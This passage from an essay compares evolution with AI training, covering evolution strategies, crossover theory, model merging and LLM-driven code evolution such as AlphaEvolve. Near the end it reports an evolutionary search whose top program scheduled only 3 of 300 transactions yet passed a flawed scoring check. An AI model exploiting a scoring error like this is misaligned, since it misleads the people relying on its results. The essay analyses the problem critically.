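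Delayed rewards make the sampling noisier. If a model writes a thousand words and gets a single mark at the end, reinforcement learning has to spread the credit over all the random choices it made, including the bad ones. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evolution strategy makes its random choice once, when it perturbs the weights, and each perturbed copy can then answer without further randomness. The paper cites an earlier theoretical analysis in which the difficulty of searching over weights grows with the square of their number, while the difficulty of searching over actions grows with the fourth power of the delay. Evolution strategies therefore have the advantage when delays are long, but lose it to reinforcement learning when networks are large, unless only a few directions in weight space affect performance.

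Even where a slope exists, it can be misleading. Dailey and colleagues measured the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model, Qwen 2.5, on small Sudoku puzzles while moving its weights along a random line. The accuracy jumped up and down over distances far shorter than a typical perturbation, so the slope would mostly have reflected the nearest bump. Larger perturbations average over the bumps. Perturbations of 0.001 per weight trained the model much better than those of 0.0001, even though the smaller ones produced more copies that beat the original.

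With the larger perturbations, all 30 copies were worse than the original for long periods, but the original still improved from one update to the next. In so many dimensions, random perturbations have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. The differences between the scores still show which directions are better. The strictest version of the acceptance rule in the previous section, which keeps only harmless changes, would have stopped the search. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, with its perturbation scaled down to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but less than when they combined all 30.

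Backpropagation has practical limits too. It has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass, and Adam also has to store its running averages. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, estimate that training a 30-billion-weight model takes about 600 gigabytes of memory with Adam, compared with 60 for a method that uses only forward passes. An evolution strategy also needs less communication between machines, because each can recreate the others' perturbations from a shared list of random seeds, so they only have to exchange scores.

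### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Evolution strategies first attracted wide interest as an alternative to reinforcement learning in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues used them to train networks for games and control tasks. According to Qiu and colleagues, evolution strategies achieved results comparable to those of reinforcement learning but needed more samples. Networks in such experiments had at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues give the population size as 10,000, while Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give a maximum of 1,440.

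Qiu and colleagues then applied the method to all the weights of seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, using a population of 30. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared the method with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, giving each the same number of training evaluations. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The evolution strategy did best on all seven models. It raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings and 17.9 for PPO. In most cases it matched the reinforcement learning methods with less than a fifth of the evaluations.

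*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two of the smaller models and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Its lead was between 0.3 and 4.1 points in six of them and 22.4 points in the seventh, Countdown on a Llama model. The studies disagree in their Countdown results for the two models.

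| Countdown accuracy (%) | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | Best GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies on the Llama model, while GRPO did more than twice as well in the second. On the Qwen model both methods improved, but GRPO improved far more. Much of the evolution strategy's advantage in Qiu and colleagues' study may therefore come from weak GRPO runs, although they searched for good settings for each model. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the discrepancy. They also found that the evolution strategy moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO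 did and damaged some of the model's earlier abilities.

Sarkar and colleagues compared the methods by time on the same hardware. An ordinary perturbation of a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs needs nearly 17 million random numbers, and each copy needs its own set. Their method, EGGROLL, makes the perturbation by multiplying two lists of 4,096 random numbers. The copies can then share most of the arithmetic, and large populations run at up to 91 per cent of the speed of simply using the model. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this approximation adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at that width.

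On Countdown, with a 1.5-billion-weight model and one graphics processor (GPU), EGGROLL reached 35 per cent accuracy and GRPO 23 per cent in the same time. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers in parallel, compared with 64 for GRPO. It also did better than GRPO on school mathematics with a 7-billion-weight model. EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13 to 30 per cent after 12 hours on 32 GPUs, but Sarkar and colleagues could not run GRPO for comparison because Adam needed too much memory. They chose a recurrent network that allows unusually large populations, so the speed gain might be smaller on the transformers that most language models use. With Qwen transformers, the two methods performed similarly.

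All of these tasks have a right-or-wrong score. When the fine-tuning data contain the exact text the model should produce, backpropagation can calculate the gradient directly, and the main remaining advantage of evolution strategies is that they use less memory. *FZOO* (2025) notes that none of the gradient-free estimators in a recent benchmark came close to Adam's speed while using only as much memory as running the model requires.

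### Training from scratch

A network that starts with random weights has no existing abilities to select from. Pretraining also has an exact gradient at every step, because the training text contains the correct next word. Both favour backpropagation, and the evidence for evolution strategies is much weaker for pretraining.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model from scratch, with six layers and weights stored as 8-bit integers. Its only nonlinearity came from clipping numbers that went out of range, so ordinary backpropagation would have been a poor fit. They tested populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest predicted text with an error of 3.40 bits per byte, and the smallest did much worse. A transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation had an error of 3.58, but the largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

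That experiment shows that a very large population can train a language model from scratch, but the figure of 180 doesn't measure how much faster gradients are. The two networks had different architectures, and the evolved one finished with the better score. The comparison run also used plain stochastic gradient descent rather than Adam, and both methods used the same small batches of text. With unlimited text, an engineer could have used the extra GPU-hours to train the transformer on more data.

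Chaubard and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed by dividing the network. They trained models with 8.44 million weights for about 150 GPU-hours and used the exact gradient only for the output layer. A single network reached an error of 2.00 nats per byte (not directly comparable with the bits above) with either 64 or 1,024 perturbations per update, because using more perturbations left time for fewer updates. EGGROLL reached 2.21. Two half-sized networks, trained on different parts of the data and combined afterwards, reached 1.76. Each half had its own score, so random changes to one did not obscure the effect of changes to the other. This follows from the dimension argument, although the smaller networks also ran faster. However, neither half can learn from what the other has learned.

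Claims at a larger scale are harder to assess. *EA4LLM* (2025) reports that an evolution strategy with a population of 30 steadily reduced the pretraining loss of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. A falling loss shows that the models are learning something, but not how long they would take to match models trained by backpropagation. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) reports that gradients estimated from forward passes fail at pretraining. Its method instead supplements backpropagation with curvature estimated from forward passes.

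Small populations can train some networks from scratch. Dailey and colleagues used a population of 16 to train a 60,000-weight network, starting from random weights, to recognise images of handwritten digits. But that task is much narrower than predicting text, and probably involves fewer directions that matter.

### Which part of AI development gets the advantage

The gradient's advantage is largest in pretraining. For a billion-weight network, the calculations put it between a few hundred times and hundreds of millions of times. The true figure is probably well above the low end, because learning a language involves more directions than adapting to one task. The experiments don't narrow this range much. In fine-tuning with right-or-wrong scores, the two approaches are close enough that the implementation and the available memory can determine which does better. But the evolution strategies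 used for fine-tuning started from models that gradient descent had already trained, so their success doesn't show that mutation and selection could have produced those models with a reasonable amount of computation.

Design search gets no such advantage in choosing what to try, because the engineer has to build and test each new version. Gradient descent may shorten each test by training the candidate quickly, but it does not indicate which candidate to build next. The claim that AI will outpace evolution by a factor of millions because it uses gradients therefore applies only to training weights. A comparable gain in self-design would have to come from better proposals, so that fewer need testing.

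## What does crossover add, and does AI development have it?

Crossover combines improvements that arose in different lineages. In a large population this can save a very large number of generations, and because it needs no gradient, design search might benefit in the same way. AI developers do combine separate improvements by merging the weights of related models, having language models write one program from two existing ones, and using each other's published ideas. These methods often save work, but there is little evidence that any of them gives the speed-up that theory predicts for sexual populations. One reason is that the predicted speed-up is measured in generations, while developers must spend resources on every candidate they test.

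### Why recombination helps

Suppose one cell in a population acquires a mutation that lets it digest a new sugar, and another acquires one that protects it from heat. If the cells reproduce only by dividing, their descendants compete, and when one lineage takes over, the other's improvement disappears. The lost mutation then has to occur again in the winning lineage before any cell has both. In a sexual population, some descendants can inherit both. The geneticists R. A. Fisher and H. J. Muller made this argument around 1930.

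The physicist David MacKay quantified what crossover adds in chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome is a row of G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

In a random genome of 100 million sites, about half the sites are already good. MacKay counts a perfect genome as containing one bit per site, or 100 million bits. Only 50 million sites need correcting, so each correction accounts for about two bits.

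In an asexual population where three-quarters of the sites are good and each child has one new mutation on average, three mutations in four damage a good site, so the average child is half a site worse than its parent. Keeping the fitter half of the children raises the average by about one site. The net gain is half a site, or one bit, per generation. More mutation doesn't help. With four mutations per child, the average damage rises to two sites. The gain from selection only doubles, also to about two sites, because variation grows with the square root of the number of mutations, so progress stops. At about one bit per generation, reaching a perfect genome takes roughly 100 million generations.

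With recombination, a child takes each site at random from one parent or the other. Two random parents differ at about 50 million sites, and their child gets the good version at half of these, give or take about 3,500. The average child is no worse than its parents, so this variation does no damage, and selection can use all of it. If f is the share of good sites, MacKay's result is

good sites gained per generation ≈ 0.62 × √(G × f × (1 − f))

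At the start, this gives about 3,100 sites, or 6,200 bits, per generation. The gain shrinks as good versions spread and variation falls, but the population still reaches a perfect genome in about 25,000 generations, about 4,000 times faster than the asexual one. Sexual populations can also tolerate far more mutation. With three-quarters of the sites good, the formula gives a gain of 2,700 sites, enough to offset more than 5,000 mutations per child.

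Several assumptions make the advantage this large:

- Each site contributes the same amount to fitness, whatever the other sites contain.
- Both versions of nearly every site are present from the start.
- Children inherit each site independently, whereas real chromosomes pass on long stretches together.
- The population is large enough that good versions rarely disappear by chance.

Watkins's *Precision of adaptation* argues that sexual evolution has a much higher channel capacity than asexual evolution, meaning that selection can put more information into the genome per generation, but that using this capacity requires "distributed genetic codes". A trait that depends on many sites, each with a small effect, meets this condition much better than one that depends on a single switch.

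### Generations and candidates

MacKay compares two populations, but an engineer could also use a hill climber, which keeps one candidate, changes one random site at a time and reverses any change that lowers the score. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalise MacKay's models partly to help with such comparisons. A rough calculation for the 100-million-site genome shows why the choice of unit matters, assuming populations of 100,000, which should be enough to keep nearly all the good versions.

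| Search | Rounds, one after another | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|
| Asexual population | 100 million | 20 trillion |
| Sexual population | 25,000 | 5 billion |
| Hill climber | 1.8 billion | 1.8 billion |

The sexual population does far better than the asexual one on both counts. It tests more candidates than the hill climber but takes less time, because it can test 200,000 children at once. In nature, these tests happen in parallel without anyone having to supply the resources. In design search, each candidate may need its own training run, so a developer would need enough computing power to do that many runs at once.

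### The Royal Road

John Holland expected crossover to give genetic algorithms an advantage over hill climbing. His building-block hypothesis was that a genetic algorithm finds short, useful pieces in different candidates and joins them into longer ones. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland proposed studying this hypothesis on fitness functions designed to contain the relevant features.

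One of these functions uses strings of 64 bits divided into eight blocks. A block earns eight points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest ran a genetic algorithm and three hill climbers on this function 200 times each. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the perfect string. A hill climber that changed one random bit at a time and kept any change that did not lower the score needed 6,179. The other two hill climbers, which were less flexible, never found the string within 256,000 evaluations.

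The main problem was hitchhiking. When one string completed a block, its descendants quickly took over the population, carrying along whatever 0s the string had elsewhere. The population was then mostly near-copies, and crossing near-copies produces almost nothing new.

To find out how fast crossover could be, Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised algorithm that detects a completed block as soon as it appears in a random string and transfers it to a saved string. By their formula, it needs about 700 evaluations. The hill climber needs roughly nine times as many, and the real genetic algorithm 88 times as many. The idealised algorithm has an unfair advantage because it is given the valuable blocks in advance, while a real genetic algorithm has only the total score to go on.

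Crossover did better on a later function with 128 bits and a small, equal reward for each new level of combination. The genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much sooner than the hill climber, and the third about twice as often. Neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations. So the Royal Road results don't refute the building-block hypothesis, but they show that a problem made of building blocks isn't enough for crossover to help. Selection also has to be slow enough to preserve variety and strong enough to keep the blocks already found.

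### Genes that work with many partners

In both MacKay's model and the Royal Road, a good piece is good whatever other pieces it is combined with. Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped this assumption in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution* (2008). They argued that sex favours genes that do well in many different combinations, and that it is not especially good at finding the best combination.

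For example, suppose one gene has two versions, A and B, and a second gene has ten. A has a fitness of 1.2 with one of those ten, its ideal partner, and 0.7 with the other nine. B has a fitness of 1.1 with all ten. If every combination is equally common at first, an asexual population ends up with A and its ideal partner, because that pair is the fittest and offspring inherit it intact. In a sexual population, recombination keeps separating A from its ideal partner. A's average fitness starts at 0.75, so B spreads, and A dies out before its ideal partner becomes common enough to raise A's average above B's. The sexual population loses the fittest pair but keeps a version of the first gene that works well with every version of the second.

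AI training already uses a version of this idea. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) gave this theory of sex as a motivation for dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Each unit therefore has to be useful in combination with many different sets of other units. Dropout is part of ordinary gradient training and needs no second parent, which suggests that developers can get at least some of this benefit without crossover.

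### Why two networks rarely cross well

Crossover adds less to weight training than to biological evolution, because a gradient already adjusts every weight at once. In MacKay's additive model, a single gradient calculation would give the direction in which to change all 100 million sites. Crossover might still be useful for combining networks that developers have trained separately, but the obvious method usually fails.

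Two small networks that recognise shapes might each have two hidden units, with the first detecting vertical lines and the second horizontal lines in one network, and the reverse in the other. Both work equally well, because the order of the units makes no difference as long as their connections move with them. But a child that takes its first unit from the first network and its second unit from the other has two detectors for vertical lines and none for horizontal ones. Averaging the weights is no better, since it mixes the two detectors in each position. A layer with ten units has 3.6 million equivalent orders, and two networks trained from different random starting weights have almost no chance of ending up with the same one.

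Chromosomes avoid this problem because members of a species inherit their genes in nearly the same order from common ancestors. If two developers fine-tune copies of one pretrained model, their networks can share an order for the same reason, since each unit usually keeps roughly the role it had in the original. *EvoPref* (2026) cites evidence that networks with the same initial weights can reach good solutions, and that every point on the straight line between those solutions is also good. It also cites evidence that averaging fine-tuned models improves accuracy when they lie in the same basin of the error surface.

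Developers usually merge such models by combining their changes from the original. If a model's weights start at (1.0, 1.0) and training in mathematics moves them to (1.4, 1.0), the difference, (0.4, 0), is called a task vector. Suppose training the original in Japanese gives a task vector of (0, −0.3). Adding both vectors to the original weights gives (1.4, 0.7), which keeps both changes in full, whereas averaging the two trained models gives (1.2, 0.85), which keeps half of each.

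Real task vectors overlap and may conflict where they do. *EvoPref* describes two remedies. TIES removes redundant changes and resolves conflicts in their sign, while DARE drops most changes at random and enlarges the rest. Tests of DARE indicated that 90 to 99 per cent of the changes made in fine-tuning are redundant. If each parent keeps a random tenth of its changes, only about 1 per cent of the weights will have changes from both.

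A commenter in the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* compares adding task vectors to giving an organism gene variants for two unrelated disorders, which often causes both disorders. The commenter calls this one of the more tenuous parallels, and I think it differs in an important way when merging means averaging. A child inherits a gene whole or not at all, whereas averaging is blending inheritance, which the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used as an objection to Darwin in 1867. If every child is the average of two random parents, the population's variance halves each generation, and only about a thousandth remains after ten generations. MacKay's speed-up depends on recombination preserving that variation.

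### Evolutionary model merging

Developers who merge models have to choose how much of each parent to use, and the best proportions may differ from layer to layer. Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to make this choice. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), they searched for the proportions in which to mix the parents' weights and for the path that data take through the parents' layers, which can be reordered or repeated.

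In *Model Merging* (2026), an evolutionary search produced four models that combined mathematical ability with Japanese, Romanian, German or Dutch. "Crossover" can refer here either to the search's crossover operator, which combined candidate solutions to the merging problem, or to the merging itself, which combined the models' weights. Fitness was scored on translated school mathematics problems, and answers also had to be in the right language. The merging is close to the Fisher–Muller case because the mathematical and linguistic improvements arose in separate lineages.

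Finding the recipe doesn't seem to require evolution. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next trial, can produce competitive merges with far fewer evaluations, particularly when only the mixing proportions vary. *EvoGM* (2026) describes evaluation as the bottleneck for evolutionary merging and cites attempts to reduce it by testing on fewer examples or predicting the scores.

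Other systems apply crossover to the models themselves. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) pairs models at random and merges each pair into one child, starting from a population that includes pruned copies with many weights removed. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system from Sakana AI. It starts with at least three fine-tuned versions of one base model. Crossover takes a weighted sum of two parents' task vectors, and mutation adds noise to the result. Meanwhile, a large language model writes new test problems, making them harder or easier depending on how many of the evolved models can solve them.

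Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Groups of eight evolved models beat a single much larger model by an average of 10.19 per cent, but the large model had one attempt at each question and the group had eight. A fairer comparison is with the general-purpose version of the same base model, sampled once for each model in the group.

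| Base model | Coverage gain, three attempts each (%) | Coverage gain, eight attempts each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | −0.45 | −1.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | +0.40 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | +0.49 | +1.54 |
| DeepSeek V1, 7 billion weights | +9.35 | +7.04 |

Most of the average gain comes from the DeepSeek model. With eight attempts, the three Qwen models gained only 0.37 per cent on average. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of crossover from the effects of the mutation, selection and new test problems used with it.

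Merging therefore provides the basic benefit of recombination, since it can combine separately trained abilities in one model without further training. But it falls far short of MacKay's conditions, because a few parents supply all the initial variety, and a search that sets only a handful of mixing proportions cannot choose separately among the millions of differences between those parents.

### Language models as the crossover operator

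Blind crossover works even less well for program code than for weights, because half of one program followed by half of another will rarely run. A language model can instead read both programs and write a third. *EvoMaestro* (2026) calls it mutation when the model reads one parent and proposes an edit, and crossover when the model reads two or more parents and combines their ideas.

In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of this by listing several parents in a prompt, one per line, and treating whatever the model wrote next as the offspring. They didn't tell the model to combine anything, but it had learned to continue patterns, so its offspring tended to resemble the parents. With six-bit strings, the model produced the most new offspring when given four parents. With five, it more often copied one of them.

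They then compared the method with ordinary crossover on a tiny version of MacKay's problem, which scores a string of ten bits by its number of 1s. Ordinary crossover with some mutation found the perfect string in all 20 runs. The language model found it in 16, although its populations had a higher average score. Bit strings contain little meaning that a language model can use. On a harder task, finding a formula to fit a set of data, a model trained on scientific papers produced formulas about as good as those from a standard genetic-programming tool, while a general-purpose model of similar size did worse. The language model's advantage seems to come from what it learned about the material in training, which the theory of recombination does not cover.

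Later systems explicitly instruct a language model to combine candidates. *AutoICE* (2025), which evolves C programs, picks two parents from the fittest programs and has a language model refine one using the logic of the other. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) evolves system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. It lists the problems on which each prompt did better than the others. A language model then judges whether a specific principle explains each success, since a single win may be luck, and edits the best prompt accordingly. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent learn from how an agent in another lineage handled the same task, without splicing their source files.

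These methods are closer to the idealised algorithm in the Royal Road analysis than to sex. They try to identify the valuable piece and transfer only that, so they could need far fewer candidates than random crossover. But the language model may pick the wrong piece. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) distinguishes a program inspired by two parents from a literal exchange of parts, and warns that an inherited fragment "does not carry inherited fitness". The system still has to run and score the new program, however good its parents were.

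Literal splicing can still produce text that a language model would rarely write. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) analyses a crossover that joins the beginning of one answer to the end of another, written independently by the same model. Each half is typical of the model, but the second was not written to follow the first, so the combined answer can be very different from the model's normal output. This helps when a search is stuck, but it can break code, because a program often works only if its two halves fit together.

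Crossover needs parents that differ. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines how programs converge when a language model edits them repeatedly without selection. If the model's own tendencies make lineages alike, as hitchhiking did in the Royal Road experiments, combining two parents may produce little that is new. One alternative is to learn from a longer record of past candidates. *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* (Hartl, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced recombination with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and trained it on those candidates and their scores to produce new ones. When two peaks in a simple fitness function repeatedly swapped positions, this method followed the higher one, while most of the population of the evolution strategy CMA-ES stayed near a single peak.

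### Researchers who combine published ideas

Human researchers were combining separate improvements long before language models could. The transformer, introduced in 2017, used attention, residual connections, layer normalisation and the Adam optimiser, all from earlier papers by different groups. Publication removes the competition between lineages that slows adaptation in an asexual population. A laboratory can adopt a rival's idea without giving up its own, and it can draw on hundreds of sources rather than two parents. When companies keep their methods secret, their research becomes more like a set of separate lineages, though employees who change jobs still carry ideas between them.

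Whether researchers also get MacKay's gain depends on how they test the ideas. Suppose a laboratory has twenty possible changes to a training method and can do forty runs. If it tests the changes one at a time, each gets two runs. If every run instead includes a random half of the changes, each change is present in about twenty runs and absent from about twenty, so all forty runs provide evidence about it. Statisticians call this a factorial experiment, and Fisher developed the method at about the same time as his argument for sex. Like the sexual population, it is efficient because each score provides information about many differences at once.

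It also depends on similar assumptions. The effects need to roughly add up, and a bad change must not ruin the whole run. If each change has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the program, a run with ten changes will work only 35 per cent of the time. A careful engineer would therefore test the changes separately first, which makes the combined run much more likely to work but gives up most of the saving.

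## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

A language model can read a program, work out why it does badly and change several parts of it together, so it needs far fewer attempts than random editing. The search still has to run and score every attempt. These systems also use evolution, making good programs the parents of later ones. In comparisons with equal budgets, this has usually improved the final score by only a few per cent over asking the same model for a solution many times and keeping the best.

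### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, found new mathematical constructions by using a language model to repeatedly rewrite one short Python function. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that FunSearch used millions of samples from small models and did not benefit from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models.

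The user supplies a starting program, a description of the problem and an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns its scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following cycle, which Novikov and colleagues illustrate with a program that trains an image classifier:

1. **Choose parents.** A database supplies one program to improve and several others as inspiration. It favours high scores but also keeps programs of different kinds, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.
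2. **Prompt the model.** The prompt contains these programs and their scores. In the example, an older program classifies 79.6 per cent of images correctly and the current one 86.2 per cent.
3. **Edit.** The model replies with passages of code to find and replace. Here it doubles the number of blocks in the network from three to six and adds a penalty on large weights. It explains that a bigger network can learn more complex features and that the penalty should prevent overfitting.
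4. **Score.** The evaluation function trains the new classifier and measures its accuracy. Cheap tests come first, so that faulty programs drop out early. A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing.
5. **Store.** The new program and its scores go into the database, where it may become a parent in a later cycle.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that mimics natural selection, with the model "mutating" the better programs. The comparison with selection is good, but biological mutation is blind, whereas the model receives the scores and gives a reason for its change, much as Turing's experimenter would.

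### Results at Google

Google has used AlphaEvolve on the systems that train and run its own models. Novikov and colleagues describe four applications and how Google checked each one.

| Application | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulation on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measurements after deployment |
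| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | Running times on real chips, with half of the input sizes kept back for testing |
| The attention calculation in a transformer | 32% faster, and 15% for the code around it | Random inputs, then experts confirmed that it was correct for all inputs |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Chip designers confirmed that it still worked correctly |

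The Gemini result is the closest to self-design, because Gemini models proposed the changes that made Gemini's training faster. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate, and say that Google's other chip-design tools found the circuit improvement independently, so AlphaEvolve's main benefit there was making the change earlier. The amount of labour saved is less certain than the gain in speed. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering on the matrix routine with days of automated experiments, but the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks.

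A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that had taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and helped make compiled software nearly 9 per cent smaller. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said that a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit it proposed had gone into the next TPU, but gave no figure for the saving. One outside customer, the payments company Klarna, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

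The system's developer selected these successes. The account omits how many projects failed and what another method would have found with the same computing power. It is good evidence that the whole system is useful, but it can't show how much evolution contributed.

### What the evolutionary loop adds

Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaEvolve by removing them one at a time on two problems: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one (the kissing number problem). In the version without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time. This version did worse on both problems for the same computing budget, as did a version with no background information in the prompt. On the matrix problem, results were also worse when the system used only a small model or could change only one part of the program.

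Evolution helped on both problems, but the alternative it was compared with may have been weak. A model that has to keep editing a crude starting program might do worse than one that can write a fresh solution.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared code evolution with simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They did not have access to AlphaEvolve, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, Gemini 2.5 models and a prompt with few expert hints. Repeated sampling, which asks the model for many independent solutions and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine.

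Another method showed the model a few of its own earlier programs, chosen at random from those that had run successfully, regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems. This method has a kind of inheritance but no selection until the end, so on these problems most of the benefit of building on earlier work did not depend on choosing the best parents. However, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of the individual wins may be luck.

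On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, by contrast, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while ShinkaEvolve reached only 402 and the two simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution, but it does show that a result from a $20 search may not hold for a harder one.

A fixed budget can also be counted in either candidate programs or tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually give each method the same number of candidate programs. An evolutionary prompt includes the current program and part of the database, so each proposal used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent request. They ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, 40 times each, and compared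 them with 8,000 independent samples per task.

| Task | Evolution's lead with equal numbers of programs | Evolution's lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle is as large as possible) | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
| Cloudcast (sending data cheaply between data centres) | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
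| Scheduling database transactions | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| PRISM (scheduling work for language models) | 0% | 0% |

Counting tokens reduced evolutionary search's average lead over repeated sampling only from 9 to 7 per cent, but checking the winning programs made a far bigger difference. On transaction scheduling, one evolutionary system scored five times as high as repeated sampling because its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions and the scoring code accepted it. Once Oved and colleagues excluded programs like this, the lead was 2 per cent. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. Selection spreads whatever scores well, so an evolutionary search can be particularly prone to spreading programs that exploit a scoring error.

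I don't think these results show that the loop is nearly worthless. Oved and colleagues had to stop the comparison when their independent samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs. By then repeated sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks and evolution had not, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution. A gain of a few per cent can also matter a great deal. AlphaEvolve set a circle-packing record by raising the sum of the radii from 2.6340 to 2.6358, an increase of less than 0.1 per cent.

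The Heilbronn results suggest that evolution is worth the extra computation when improvements can accumulate, as in Arthur's combination lock. In the Heilbronn problem, editing a good arrangement keeps producing better ones. On the other four tasks, the model could write a program nearly as good as the evolved one in a single attempt, so evolution had little to add.

A population may be unnecessary even where building on earlier programs helps. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes a simpler method, which Oved and colleagues describe as repeatedly sampling edits to the best verified program. This is a form of hill climbing in which a language model proposes the edits.

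Many rankings also compare evolutionary systems with one another. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Such rankings may not hold at other budgets. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a task on which the system that looked worst in a single run was the best when each system had forty runs.

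### Tuning and problem-setting

A search can improve its score without finding a new method. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the full records of 121 runs by four evolutionary systems. On mathematical problems, they took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only the numbers in them, using 24 trials of Bayesian optimisation. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one Heilbronn run, evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

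An older method that uses less compute could therefore have made much of the late progress in these runs. The language model's distinctive contribution was probably finding the program's structure earlier on.

People also contribute a lot before the search starts. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to lower a bound as far as possible in an uncertainty inequality, a result from the mathematics of waves. AlphaEvolve lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow more kinds of function, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

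*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. None of the systems described here changes its own problem statement. In biological terms, people choose both the environment and the first organism, and on some problems that choice matters more than anything the search does afterwards.

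### Spiro's beneficial fraction

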